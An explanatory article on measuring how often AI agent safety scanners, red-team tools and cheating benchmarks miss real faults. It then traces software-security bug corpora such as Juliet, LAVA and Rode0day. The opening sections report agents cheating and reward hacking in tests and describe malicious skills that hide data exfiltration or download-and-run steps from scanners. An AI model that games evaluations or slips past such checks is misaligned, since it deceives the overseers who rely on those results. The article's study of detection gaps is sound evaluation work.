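# Measuring the miss rate of AI agent safety scanners and red-team tools

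## What is a miss rate, and why is it hard to know for a safety tool?

A miss rate is the share of real faults that a tool fails to report. A smoke alarm that misses one fire in ten has a miss rate of 10%. The same measure applies to tools that check AI agents, which are language models that act through files, email, a command line or other software. An agent can delete the wrong files, leak a password or obey instructions that a stranger hid in a web page, so developers and their customers run automated checks before they put an agent to work. Some checks inspect the add-ons that an agent installs. Others attack the agent or observe how it behaves in staged tasks.

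When a check reports a problem, a person can usually examine it and decide whether it is real. An empty result is harder to interpret because it looks the same whether the agent is safe or the test was too weak to expose the danger.

Gray Swan, a security company, opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to the public in December 2026. The tracker lists how often each model's agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures can be used to rank models on the same tasks, but they include no estimate of the cheating that the 25 scenarios fail to provoke.

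### Four counts and the rates that come from them

To score a tool, an evaluator needs items whose true condition somebody has established independently of the tool. That knowledge is called the ground truth, and a collection of items labelled this way is called a corpus. *Proof, Not Promises*, which describes how the payments company Block tests its code scanners, lists four possible outcomes: what the scanner caught, what it invented, what it missed and what it correctly ignored. It adds that most comparisons leave out the last outcome because nobody has labelled harmless code that looks dangerous.

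ClawHub is a public hub for skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to learn a task. A malicious skill might include an instruction to upload a customer file to an outside server, described as a validation step. ClawHub checks submitted skills with its own scanner, which uses fixed rules and no language model. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this scanner, under the name ClawHub-Mod, on 1,477 labelled skills as part of a comparison of six scanners.

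| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 66 (true positives) | 820 (false negatives) | 886 |
| Benign skills | 0 (false positives) | 591 (true negatives) | 591 |
| Total | 66 | 1,411 | 1,477 |

The standard rates follow by division:

- Recall is the share of real faults that the tool reports: 66 / 886 = 7.4%.
- The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is 1 minus recall: 820 / 886 = 92.6%.
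- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the tool wrongly flags: 0 / 591 = 0%.
- Precision is the share of the tool's alarms that are correct: 66 / 66 = 100%.

ClawHub-Mod thus has perfect precision but misses more than nine in ten malicious skills. This is possible because precision depends only on the skills that the scanner blocked. A reviewer who checked its 66 alarms would have found them all justified and might have concluded that the scanner was excellent, because the 820 malicious skills it missed raised no alarm. A clean verdict gave someone deciding whether to install a skill almost no information, because 60% of all skills in the corpus were malicious, compared with 58% of those that passed the scan.

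The 92.6% miss rate is for ClawHub-Mod alone, not for ClawHub as a whole, which also checks skills with scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent. Yang and colleagues measured it on a copy of ClawHub-Mod that they rebuilt from its source code. They compared the copy with ClawHub's published reports on only six skills, and its decisions and findings matched on all six.

Precision also changes with the mix of items, even for the same tool. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. On a corpus of 500 malicious and 500 benign skills, it raises 475 alarms, of which 450 are correct, a precision of 95%. On a hub with 100 malicious skills among 60,000, it raises 3,085 alarms, of which 90 are correct, a precision of 3%. Its miss rate is 10% in both places. A miss rate measured on a test corpus is therefore more likely than precision to hold outside it, if the malicious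 items in the corpus resemble the ones outside, which is a big assumption.

A miss rate also depends on the operating point, the threshold at which a finding counts as an alarm. ClawHub-Mod sorts skills into clean, suspicious and malicious, and Yang and colleagues counted only the "malicious" verdict as a block. If they had also counted "suspicious", the scanner would have caught at least as many malicious skills and flagged at least as many benign ones. A scanner that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero but would be useless, so a miss rate is nearly meaningless without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

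### The missing denominator

Outside a labelled corpus, nobody knows the total number of real faults. A hub operator can count the skills its scanner blocked and, with enough staff, check which alarms were correct, which gives the scanner's precision. But the miss rate is the share of all real faults that the scanner missed, so calculating it requires a total that includes the faults nobody has found.

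Yang and colleagues cite an earlier search of 98,380 public skills that confirmed 157 as malicious. The search's miss rate can't be calculated from that count alone, because it also depends on how many malicious skills went unnoticed. If another 157 did, the search missed half of the malicious skills, and if another 1,500 did, it missed about nine in ten.

Published figures on cheating by agents have the same gap. NIST, the US standards agency, used an automated tool to search the records of past test runs, and people then confirmed each case of successful cheating that the tool reported. This review removes false alarms but does not catch cheating that the tool missed. NIST warns that its figures show what the tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

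The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated the false-negative rate of its monitor, a language model that reads the full record of a run, by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The institute still presents its results as lower bounds. That seems right, since cheating found by hand is probably easier to spot than average, and a miss rate measured on such examples would then be too low.

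Audits of hacking exercises show how widely counts of cheating can differ. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes under the ordinary prompt. Earlier audits of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, had found it in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis concludes that cheating is ten times worse than people had thought. The comparison does not quite support that, because the audits covered different models and runs, and 0.3% is a share of all logs while 37.1% is a share of passes. Some of the gap may be cheating that the earlier audits missed, and some may be a real difference in how much the agents cheated.

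An obvious remedy is to check a sample of the items that the tool did not flag. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, did this for a set of tasks that record reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a weakness in the scoring and leaves the intended work undone. A manual review of 50 runs that the automatic classifier had not flagged found no reward hacking. This is encouraging, but the sample is small enough that, at 95% confidence, almost 6% of unflagged runs could still contain it. If the classifier flags about 6% of all runs, which is realistic for this benchmark, that much undetected reward hacking would put its miss rate near one half. Rarer faults require a manual review of more unflagged items.

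The other approach is to start with a known number of faults. Software engineers do this by planting bugs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does it for cheating agents by building detectable cheats into command-line tasks, so that a program can tell when an agent has used one, without a human or model judging. This gives a denominator for the miss rate, but it leaves out any cheat an agent invents that the evaluator didn't think of.

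### What each kind of tool examines

What goes into the denominator depends on the tool, and four kinds matter here.

A scanner inspects a skill or other component, usually without running it, and classifies it as safe or unsafe to install. Each malicious component that the scanner passes counts as one miss. Miss rates are easiest to measure for scanners because skills are separate objects that an evaluator can label and count.

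Red-team tools attack a running model or agent. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes the most widely used ones, including Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's garak and Promptfoo. All of them generate hostile prompts, send them to the target and score the replies with a judge, which may be a fixed rule or another language model. PyRIT can also spread an attack over several turns, or pass a prompt through converters that translate or encode it. For these tools, a miss is an exploitable weakness that the tool does not report, either because none of its attacks worked or because the judge did not flag one that did.

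Researchers usually report red-team results as an attack success rate, which readers can easily mistake for recall. Dheekonda and colleagues report a rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout model, meaning that about 85% of the attacks their tool tried succeeded. The rate excludes weaknesses the tool never tried to exploit, and nobody knows how many there are. It is also unclear how to count them, since a thousand wordings of one trick might count as one weakness or a thousand.

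Fixed test suites give every model the same prompts or tasks so that results are comparable. Examples are HarmBench, which measures how well models resist attempts to extract harmful answers, and Gray Swan's cheating test. A suite misses when an agent that behaves dangerously in use still scores well. The natural unit for counting misses is therefore an unsafe agent, or an unsafe version of a safe one. Measuring the miss rate means running the suite on agents the evaluator knows are unsafe.

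An auditor is a model that looks for hidden or unwanted behaviour in another model by questioning it or setting up situations for it. A miss occurs when the behaviour is present and the auditor finishes without identifying it. The miss rate is the share of the behaviours present that the auditor misses, and an evaluator can know how many are present only by training them into models on purpose.

### Where a fault gets lost

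A fault has to pass through up to four stages before a tool's user hears of it. The tool must reach it, trigger it, recognise it and act on it. The chance of a report is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the one before:

recall = P(reached) × P(triggered) × P(recognised) × P(acted on)

The losses compound. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten at every stage reports only 66% of faults and misses 34%.

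A scanner can miss a fault simply because it was never given the code or text that contains it. An outside researcher reported a flaw in one of Block's web applications that let an attacker run code in a victim's browser session. Block's engineers then tested three configurations of their scanner, CodeQL, on the version of the code that contained the flaw. At first, all three scored a recall of zero. CodeQL had in fact reported the flaw, but in a shared helper file that the engineers' answer key did not list. After the engineers corrected the key, the results showed that all three configurations had caught it. The flaw had escaped in practice because a gap in company policy left that code out of the scanning programme. A skill scanner that Yang and colleagues studied had a similar gap. It sends the text of a skill to a language model but leaves out whatever exceeds a size limit, and some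 malicious instructions were in the omitted text.

A tool that runs the agent has to trigger a behaviour before it can detect it, while a scanner that only reads files skips this stage. Thaman found that models which almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder variants, and suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution is achievable. A suite of only the standard tasks would have given those models a nearly clean result, even with an accurate judge and complete logs, because the tasks were too easy to bring out the cheating.

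ClawHub-Mod misses attacks mostly because its rules do not recognise them. Yang and colleagues traced each of its 820 misses to a cause. In 628 cases no rule matched the malicious behaviour, and in another 174 the attack was written in ordinary English, such as an instruction to download a program and run it as a "prerequisite", which the rules could not match. Six of the 820 were labelling errors, which shows that the ground truth can also be wrong, although removing them lowers the miss rate only from 92.6% to 92.5%.

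ClawHub-Mod found the malicious behaviour but graded it too low to block in only ten cases. In contrast, scanners that use a language model had identified the malicious content in 64.3% to 90.4% of their misses, depending on the scanner, and then rated it as minor or dismissed it on review. One let skills through because the folder held only instructions and no executable code, even though an agent follows instructions. New detection rules would help ClawHub-Mod a good deal but do little for a scanner that dismisses its own correct findings.

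A test on a corpus usually leaves out the first of these losses, because the evaluator gives the tool every item. In Block's corrected test, all three configurations had a recall of 100% on a flaw that none of them had the chance to find in production.

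## How did software security obtain bugs it could count?

Measuring a bug-finding tool's miss rate requires programs whose bugs are already known. Researchers have collected bugs that programmers made by accident, written small programs each built around a single flaw, and planted flaws in full-sized programs that people use.

*Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions*, by a NIST team that runs public trials of bug-finding tools, gives three requirements for good test material. It should resemble real software, contain enough bugs for statistically significant results, and come with ground truth. None of the material the team had used met all three. Collected bugs are real and have known locations, but there are few of them. Small artificial programs are plentiful and fully labelled but too simple. Ordinary production software is realistic and large but lacks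 ground truth.

### Bugs collected by hand

*Testing Static Analysis Tools Using Exploitable Buffer Overflows From Open Source Code* (Zitser, Lippmann and Leek, 2004) examines whether static analysers, which look for bugs by reading code without running it, could have caught serious flaws in internet servers before attackers exploited them. It uses 14 buffer overflows from BIND (domain names), Sendmail (email) and WU-FTPD (file transfers). A buffer overflow occurs when a program reads or writes outside the block of memory reserved for some data. Eleven of these let a remote attacker take full control of the machine.

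The leading analysers could not process Sendmail, which has more than 145,000 lines of code. Splint stopped at type definitions it could not parse, ARCHER crashed with a division by zero, and PolySpace C Verifier failed even with help from its maker. So the researchers cut out just enough code to reproduce each overflow, which took five to seven hours per program on average. They made a flawed and a patched version of each program, with inputs showing that the overflow occurred in the first and not in the second. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016), a later paper on planting bugs automatically that shares an author with Zitser's, reports that the whole corpus took about six months.

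| Analyser | Overflows detected | Patched lines wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PolySpace C Verifier | 87% | 50% |
| Splint | 57% | 43% |
| BOON | 5% | 5% |
| ARCHER | 1% | 0% |
| UNO | 0% | 0% |

PolySpace had a miss rate of only 13%, but when it detected an overflow, it also flagged the patched version of the same code 63% of the time. Splint did so 70% of the time (last column). A developer who fixed the bug would usually have seen the same warning again. Splint's results were not statistically distinguishable from those of a program that flagged 43% of lines at random.

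Zitser and colleagues reproduced one cause of false alarms with a toy program that sets a flag if an index is out of range and later writes to an array only if the flag is clear. The write is safe, but PolySpace still warned about it. The researchers suspect that the analyser merges the two branches of the range check and no longer links the index values to the flag's setting. Without patched versions, the test would not have revealed this weakness.

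The corpus still had only fourteen programs, so each counted for about seven percentage points of a tool's score, and it contained only bugs that somebody had already found. Once such a corpus is public, developers can also tune their tools to it. New bugs are expensive, with prices for exploitable ones starting in the mid-five figures, according to Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues.

### Small programs written to order

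The US National Security Agency took the opposite approach with Juliet, a suite of artificial test programs first released in December 2010. By version 1.2, in May 2013, Juliet held 86,864 test cases in C, C++ and Java, according to NIST. Boland and Black's *The Juliet 1.1 C/C++ and Java Test Suite* describes a typical case as a page or two of code with one specific flaw. The same flaw recurs in many variants that differ in the branches and loops around it or in the route data takes to reach it. Most cases also include similar code without the flaw, much like Zitser's patched versions. Version 1.1 covered 181 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw.

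Because scripts generate most of this code, each case takes very little effort to produce. The labels record each flaw's exact location and type, so a program can score a tool's warnings without human review.

NIST used Juliet in its Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE), a series of trials that began in 2008. NIST sends the same programs to several toolmakers, who run their own tools and return the warnings for analysis. It does not rank the products, and it publishes their results under letters. In the fifth round, SATE V, it measured eight tools on Juliet's C and C++ cases in three ways:

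- Coverage is the share of weakness types in the suite that a tool reports at all.
- Applicable recall is the share of flaws the tool finds among the types it covers.
- Discrimination credits the tool with a find only if it leaves the corresponding flawless code alone.

Applicable recall ran from 2% to 56%. Tool F, the best of the eight, still missed 44% of flaws of the types it could detect, in programs a page or two long. It also had the narrowest coverage, at 9% of types. Tool B covered 42% of types and found 25% of the flaws within them. If every type had the same number of cases, Tool F would have found about 5% of the suite's flaws and Tool B about 10%. Which tool looks better can therefore depend on whether the miss rate includes types of flaw that a tool does not look for.

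Discrimination ranged from 45% to 93%. It is a useful check because Juliet has similar numbers of flawed and flawless places in its code, so a tool that flagged all of them would have a precision of about 50% but a discrimination of zero.

SATE V also tested the tools on publicly reported vulnerabilities in two large programs, the telephone system Asterisk and the network analyser Wireshark. Recall was generally higher on Juliet than on these real flaws, although Tool A did better on the real ones. Precision was also higher on Juliet than on production code, where NIST's experts reviewed a sample of 879 warnings by hand. The NIST team suggests that Juliet's simpler code may explain both gaps. A miss rate measured on Juliet is therefore probably too low for most tools, but there were too few real vulnerabilities to estimate by how much. The experts spent a great deal of time finding the exact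 lines responsible for each one.

For the next round, SATE VI, NIST switched to planting bugs. Loembe, in *SATE VI Preliminary Results*, describes a version of Wireshark with two million lines of code and 75 bugs inserted by hand. The team used five grades to score a warning. To earn the highest grade, a tool had to identify both the source of the bad data and the place where it did damage. A "hint" identified neither but could still lead a developer to the bug, and the lowest grade was a miss. A tool's miss rate on these 75 bugs depends on whether a hint counts as a find.

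Most of the available test programs are still small. In April 2024, NIST counted more than 450,000 programs in its public reference collection, most of them a page or two long. Only 7,770 were variants engineers had made by injecting bugs into full-sized applications.

### Planting a bug and proving that it works

The simplest way to plant a bug is to make safe code less safe. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tried this on bash by replacing calls to `strncpy`, which limits how many characters it copies, with `strcpy`, which does not. Bash then crashed on startup. Other edits of this kind may leave a program working, but then nobody knows which inputs, if any, reach the flaw. The EvilCoder system similarly removed security checks from real programs but did not produce inputs to show that the resulting bugs did any harm.

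LAVA, short for Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition, edits the program and creates an input that triggers the bug at the same time. Its designers set five requirements for a useful bug:

1. It should be cheap and one of many, so that evaluators can discard a corpus once developers have tuned their tools to it.
2. The bugs should occur throughout a program's run, including late in it.
3. Each should sit among realistic branches and data flows, so that a tool has to understand the surrounding program to find it.
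4. It should come with an input that triggers it, as an existence proof.
5. Very few possible inputs should trigger it, because anyone who ran the program would notice a bug that appeared on most inputs.

LAVA first runs the program on an ordinary input and tracks where each byte of that input goes, a technique called taint analysis. It searches for bytes that the program reads but barely uses, using two measures. Liveness is the number of branches a byte has helped decide so far. The taint compute number is the depth of the calculation from the input to a value inside the program, with zero for a direct copy. If both are low, LAVA can change the bytes without sending the program down a different path.

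The paper illustrates this with a short function, `foo`. Its arguments `a`, `b` and `n` are numbers copied directly from bytes in the input file. Its other two arguments, `s` and `d`, are the memory addresses of the source and destination of a copy, and do not depend on the input. The function adds `a` and `b` to get `c`, then stops if `a` does not equal a particular constant. Otherwise it loops `n` times, adding one byte from the source to `c` each time, and then copies `n+c` bytes from `s` to `d`.

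| Number | Input bytes | Liveness at the copy | Suitable as a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | 0 to 3 | 1 | No: it decides whether the function stops early |
| `b` | 4 to 7 | 0 | Yes |
| `n` | 8 to 11 | `n` | No: it decides how often the loop runs |

The number `c` is also unsuitable. Its taint compute number is 1 after the first addition and `n+1` after the loop, so an evaluator could not easily set `c` to a chosen value.

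Next, LAVA chooses an attack point, a later place in the run where the spare value could do damage. In `foo` this is the final copy, which the standard C function `memcpy` performs. The original line is:

`memcpy(d, s, n+c);`

LAVA changes only the destination:

`memcpy(d + (b == 0x6c617661) * b, s, n+c);`

The prefix `0x` marks a hexadecimal number, and `6c617661` is the code for the letters "lava". The double equals sign tests whether `b` equals this number, yielding 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The program multiplies the result by `b` and adds the product to the address `d`. For any other value of `b`, the product is zero and the copy goes to its usual destination. When `b` matches, the destination moves by about 1.8 billion bytes and the program writes far outside the buffer.

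A four-byte field has 2³² possible values, so a random guess at `b` succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts. LAVA builds the existence proof by overwriting bytes 4 to 7 of the original input. The other bytes stay the same, so `a` still has the value that lets the function continue. The toy function was already unsafe, since `b` also feeds into the length `n+c`, but it shows how the method works.

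In real programs, the spare bytes and the attack point are often far apart. One of LAVA's bugs is in `file`, a program that identifies a file's type. The spare value appears in one source file and the attack point is in another, so LAVA inserts code that stores the value and retrieves it later. The input that triggers the bug is a copy of a standard Unix program with its first four bytes changed to "lava".

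The last step is to compile the altered program and run it on the original and modified inputs. The original input must not crash the program, and the modified input must cause a crash typical of a buffer overflow. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tested 2,000 randomly chosen candidates in each of four programs, which ranged from about 11,000 to 2.2 million lines of code. The share of candidates that worked ranged from 9.6% in bash to 53.2% in `readelf`. Among candidates with a taint compute number below 10, 51.9% worked when liveness was also below 10, but only 11.9% worked when liveness was 1,000 or more.

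One attempt to add a bug took 16 seconds in the smallest program and about nine minutes in the largest. Counting failed attempts, each working bug took between roughly 40 seconds and 50 minutes of computer time, compared with five to seven hours of skilled labour for each of Zitser's programs. The researchers estimated that the four programs could hold almost 400,000 working bugs. In *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth*, Leek (2016) planned to use this capacity to give developers new bug corpora on demand and grade their tools automatically.

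It is less clear how well LAVA met its requirement of realism. In slides about the project, Leek, Hulin and colleagues (2016) rated injected bugs as medium in realism, above artificial programs and below real bugs found by searching. They argued that a tool must correctly analyse a long stretch of unaltered program before it reaches a planted bug. The NIST team objected that LAVA changes how data flows through the program and can plant only a few types of flaw related to buffer overflows. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues did not expect LAVA to produce logic or cryptographic errors any time soon. The bugs were also unevenly spread. In `readelf`, candidates involved only two of the 12 source files because a single input had exercised so little of the code.

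LAVA also created some bugs by accident, because the code it inserted could use memory unsafely. The tools under test found some of these, and the researchers had to remove them and repeat the runs. An evaluator who plants bugs has a list of the ones added on purpose, but the program may contain others.

### How the width of a trigger decided which tool succeeded

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues ran two tools on LAVA's bugs. They withheld the tools' names because they wanted to test the corpus and did not consider this a full evaluation of the products. One tool was a fuzzer, a program that finds bugs by running software on many generated inputs. It changed input bytes at random and tracked which code ran to guide its next attempts.

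The other used symbolic execution, which treats the input bytes as unknowns in a set of equations. As it follows a path through the program, it records the condition that each branch places on those unknowns. A solver then searches for values that satisfy all the conditions. The solver can work out the value required by the test on `b` above directly, but the tool has to reach that test first. The number of paths can grow very quickly.

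The first corpus, LAVA-1, had 69 buffer overflows, each in its own copy of `file`. Fifty-nine occurred when a four-byte number in the input fell within a range whose width the researchers varied. The other ten were "knob-and-trigger" bugs, in which two bytes of the input had to match a fixed value and another two determined how far the program went past the end of the buffer. Each tool had five hours per bug.

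| Values that trigger the bug | Chance for a random value | Bugs | Found by fuzzer | Found by symbolic execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 128 | 1 in 34 million | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 16,384 | 1 in 262,144 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.1 million | 1 in 2,048 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 268 million | 1 in 16 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Knob-and-trigger | 1 in 65,536 for the trigger alone | 10 | 2 | 1 |

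The fuzzer found 20 of the 26 bugs with the two widest ranges and only one of the 33 with narrower ranges. It therefore missed 23% of the first group and 97% of the second, although the program and the type of flaw were the same. Over all 69 bugs it missed 67%, which mostly reflects how many bugs of each width the researchers chose to plant. The bugs with the widest ranges also fit LAVA's fifth requirement poorly, since Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues note that a decent set of routine tests might find them.

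Symbolic execution found six bugs and missed 91%. The researchers argue that it doesn't matter to this method how many values trigger a bug, because a solver can find the only permitted value as easily as one of millions. They argue that the tool was limited instead by how deep in the program a bug lay. This explanation fits how the method works, but six finds are too few to confirm it, and the tool found none of the 12 bugs with the widest range of triggering values.

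The way a trigger compares bytes can matter as much as how many it compares. LAVA compares all four bytes at once. If it compared them one at a time, a fuzzer that measures coverage could detect new code running after each correct byte and keep that byte. It would then need at most 256 guesses per byte, or about a thousand in all. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues recommended a mixture of trigger types for any full comparison of tools, but their prototype did not include byte-by-byte triggers.

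### Forty-one bugs out of 2,265

LAVA-1 put both tools at a disadvantage because each copy had only one bug, and the tools seem designed to run for a long time on programs that may contain many. The second corpus, LAVA-M, therefore put many bugs into each of four small Unix programs. The wider ranges and the knob-and-trigger design caused bugs to interfere with each other, so every bug in LAVA-M triggered on a single four-byte value. Each tool ran for five hours per program.

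| Program | Purpose | Bugs planted | Fuzzer | Symbolic execution | Either tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `uniq` | removes repeated lines | 28 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| `base64` | encodes and decodes data | 44 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| `md5sum` | computes checksums | 57 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| `who` | lists logged-in users | 2,136 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | | 2,265 | 16 | 27 | 41 |

Together the tools found 41 bugs and missed the other 98.2%. Both tools found only two of these bugs, both in `base64`. The researchers took the small overlap as a sign that LAVA's bugs do not favour a particular method. Overlap between tools can also help estimate how many bugs nobody has found.

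The program `who` contains 94% of the bugs. It reads a file format with many unused fields, which gave LAVA an unusual number of spare bytes. On the full corpus, symbolic execution finds 27 bugs and the fuzzer finds 16. Without `who`, symbolic execution finds only 9, the fuzzer still finds 16, and the combined miss rate falls to 82%.

It is also doubtful whether `who` contains 2,136 separate bugs. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues counted each pairing of a spare value with an attack point as one bug, on the grounds that a tool has to analyze each pairing differently. Many of these bugs shared an attack point, and the symbolic execution tool could find only one bug at each, because once it had covered the code there, it did not search for a second input that caused the same crash. All 18 of the bugs it found in `who` used one of two spare values and occurred early in the run. Repairing the code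 at one attack point might therefore remove many of the listed bugs.

Some of the other failures were more informative about the tools. In `md5sum`, symbolic execution never got past the first use of the hash function, which scrambles its input. The fuzzer found nothing in `who` in the first five hours, possibly because its starting file was too large to explore by random changes, but found one bug in the sixth.

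Something other than blind guessing probably helped the fuzzer find its 16 bugs. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues attribute them to guessing the right four bytes in the right position. But to try every value of one four-byte field in five hours, a fuzzer would have to run the program nearly 240,000 times a second, and this one had found none of the 12 single-value bugs in LAVA-1. Within a few years, newer fuzzers were finding nearly every bug in LAVA-M.

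Both experiments measured only misses, although false alarms would have been easy to count for these two tools. Each tool reports a bug together with an input, and an evaluator can run the program on that input to see whether the overflow occurs. A static analyser usually reports only a line of code, and Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues knew of no way to measure its false alarms without extensive manual work.

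## Why did finding planted bugs not mean finding real ones?

In 2016, a fuzzer and a symbolic execution tool together missed 98.2% of the bugs in LAVA-M. Two years later, *Angora* (Chen and Chen, 2018) presented a fuzzer that found every listed bug in three of LAVA-M's four programs, and more than 1,500 of the 2,136 in `who` within 45 minutes. RedQueen, another new fuzzer, missed only two of the 2,265 listed bugs, according to *Fuzzing with Quantitative and Adaptive Hot-Bytes Identification* (2023).

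These scores did not carry over to ordinary software. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites a comparison in which Angora found almost all of LAVA's bugs and AFL, an older and simpler fuzzer, did worse. But on some natural vulnerabilities, AFL found more than Angora over eight 24-hour runs.

The list of planted bugs was also incomplete. Angora triggered 103 bugs that LAVA's designers had inserted but left off the list because they never managed to trigger them. Finch, the fuzzer introduced in the 2023 paper, found 61 bugs in `md5sum`, which has 57 on the list, so its recall against that list would be 107%.

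### The trigger values were in the program

In *Of Bugs and Baselines* (2018), Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, one of LAVA's designers, tested how much of this progress required a new fuzzer. Ordinary AFL, given a list of constants extracted from each program and run for an hour per program, found nearly all the bugs in LAVA-M except those in `who`.

The method works because the compiled program must contain the four-byte number that triggers each bug, such as `0x6c617661`, to compare the input with it. The standard utility `objdump` prints the program's instructions, and a short script can collect the constants in them. AFL accepts such a list, called a dictionary, and inserts its entries into the input at different positions. If a program contains 1,000 constants, the fuzzer has 1,000 values to try at each position instead of all 4.3 billion possible four-byte numbers.

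Dolan-Gavitt also tried a modified compiler that splits each four-byte comparison into smaller ones. Anyone with the source code could use the compiler to turn LAVA's triggers into the much easier byte-by-byte kind.

The program `who` needed more effort. AFL found 1,731 of the bugs in `who`, or 81%, in 24 hours with a dictionary and split comparisons. Dolan-Gavitt also had to turn off AFL's opening phase, which applies a fixed sequence of changes to the input, because with a large dictionary AFL had completed only 12% of one stage after a full day.

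Angora was the only published tool that did better on LAVA-M than AFL with a dictionary. The gains reported for the others were mostly over the results in the original LAVA paper, which were a weak baseline. They were weak partly because the starting file for `md5sum` made the program compute 20 checksums on every run. When Dolan-Gavitt replaced it with a file that required only one, AFL could run the program more than ten times as often. The new results came from single runs, so small differences between configurations mean little, but the overall result is too large to be luck.

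### Fifty natural bugs that no fuzzer found

Dolan-Gavitt concluded that the "shelf life" of LAVA-M was nearly over and that researchers needed harder bugs. In May 2018, Fasano and colleagues launched Rode0day, a monthly contest to find newly planted bugs. In the first year, they planted thousands of bugs in more than 50 programs and evaluated 35 bug-finders.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) used programs from the contest to test whether fuzzers that do well on planted bugs also do well on natural ones. Three of the five researchers had helped design LAVA. The team ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets: the four LAVA-M programs and 16 Rode0day targets based on ten open-source programs. Runs lasted between 24 hours and 28 days, and the experiments took 733,000 hours of processor time in total.

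AFL's results again depended heavily on whether it had a dictionary, which is a list of constants. In a subset of the 24-hour runs, it found 15 of 861 planted bugs without a dictionary and 655 with one, for miss rates of 98% and 24%. Most fuzzing papers do not report this setting. QSYM, which combines fuzzing with symbolic execution, found the most bugs on ten of the 16 Rode0day targets. Angora, which had done very well on LAVA-M, failed to generate any new inputs on four of the targets.

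Three of the targets also contained natural bugs that people had publicly reported in those versions of the programs, so planted and natural bugs could be compared within the same software. A bug counted as found if any fuzzer found it in any experiment.

| Program | Purpose | Planted bugs found | Natural bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| `file` | identifies file types | 72 of 72 | 0 of 4 |
| `tcpdump` | analyses network traffic | 59 of 76 | 0 of 28 |
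| SQLite | database | 24 of 56 | 0 of 18 |
| Total | | 155 of 204 | 0 of 50 |

The fuzzers could not have triggered many of the natural bugs in this test setup, so the last column does not amount to a 100% miss rate for natural bugs. Bundt and colleagues had triggering inputs for 17 of the `tcpdump` bugs, and all 17 required command-line options that the contest did not use. Without those options, the program never runs the faulty code, whatever file a fuzzer gives it.

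Most of the natural bugs also needed AddressSanitizer to be detected. This checker stops a program as soon as it misuses memory. Without it, a program may read or write in the wrong place and keep running, so a fuzzer that looks for crashes misses the error. The researchers had left the checker off because LAVA's bugs crash the program without it, so some fuzzers may have triggered natural bugs without anyone noticing.

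Fuzzers missed other bugs because of the bugs' location in the code. Bundt and colleagues ran the 35 bug-triggering inputs they had and recorded which blocks of code each one used. In SQLite, no fuzzer had reached 3,507 of those 10,454 blocks, or 34%. In `file`, the fuzzers had reached all but 13 of 1,831 blocks, yet they missed two bugs that did not need the memory checker. To trigger either one, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside the code it normally explored.

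Planted bugs were much closer than real ones to a program's "main path", which the researchers defined as the jumps between blocks of code that fuzzers typically discovered within an hour. Of the 204 planted bugs, 172 were at most one jump away from that path, including all 72 in `file`. LAVA plants bugs along the route that a program takes on an ordinary input, and fuzzers usually start from an ordinary input too, so they begin close to the bugs. *SAVIOR* (2019) reports the same pattern in LAVA-M, where every fuzzer tested reached the code containing the bugs almost immediately and only had to match the four-byte value.

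Planting bugs further away creates a different problem, because some of them may be impossible to trigger. One Rode0day target, an image decoder, had 97 bugs at the edge of the code that earlier inputs had reached, and the fuzzers found only one. These bugs did not come with triggering inputs, and nobody can calculate a miss rate without knowing how many of the other 96 could be triggered.

The natural bugs were also probably harder than average. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been testing `file` for years, so the developers of `file` had presumably fixed the easy ones. Improved versions of two of the fuzzers later found three of the four bugs in `file`, although neither found more than one in any 24-hour run. Even allowing for all this, the evidence that planted bugs were easier to find is fairly strong for `file` and SQLite, but there was no real test for `tcpdump`.

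### Harder triggers with easy solutions

Rode0day's organisers had tried to make the triggers harder. Some bugs required three numbers from the input, *x*, *y* and *z*, to satisfy one of these equations, where *C* is a constant chosen at random for each bug:

- C(x + y) = z
- xy − z = C
- (x + 2)(y + 3)(z + 1) = C

A list of constants should be little help here, because the intended values of *x*, *y* and *z* do not appear in the program. One bug in `tcpdump` used the second equation, with *C* equal to `0xe2d6e451`. The intended solution had three separate four-byte values. When Bundt and colleagues examined the inputs that the fuzzers had generated, they found two shortcuts:

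- If *x* and *y* are both 0, the equation becomes −z = C, which leaves one fixed value to find.
- If *y* is 1 and *z* is 0, it becomes x = C, and *C* is in the dictionary.

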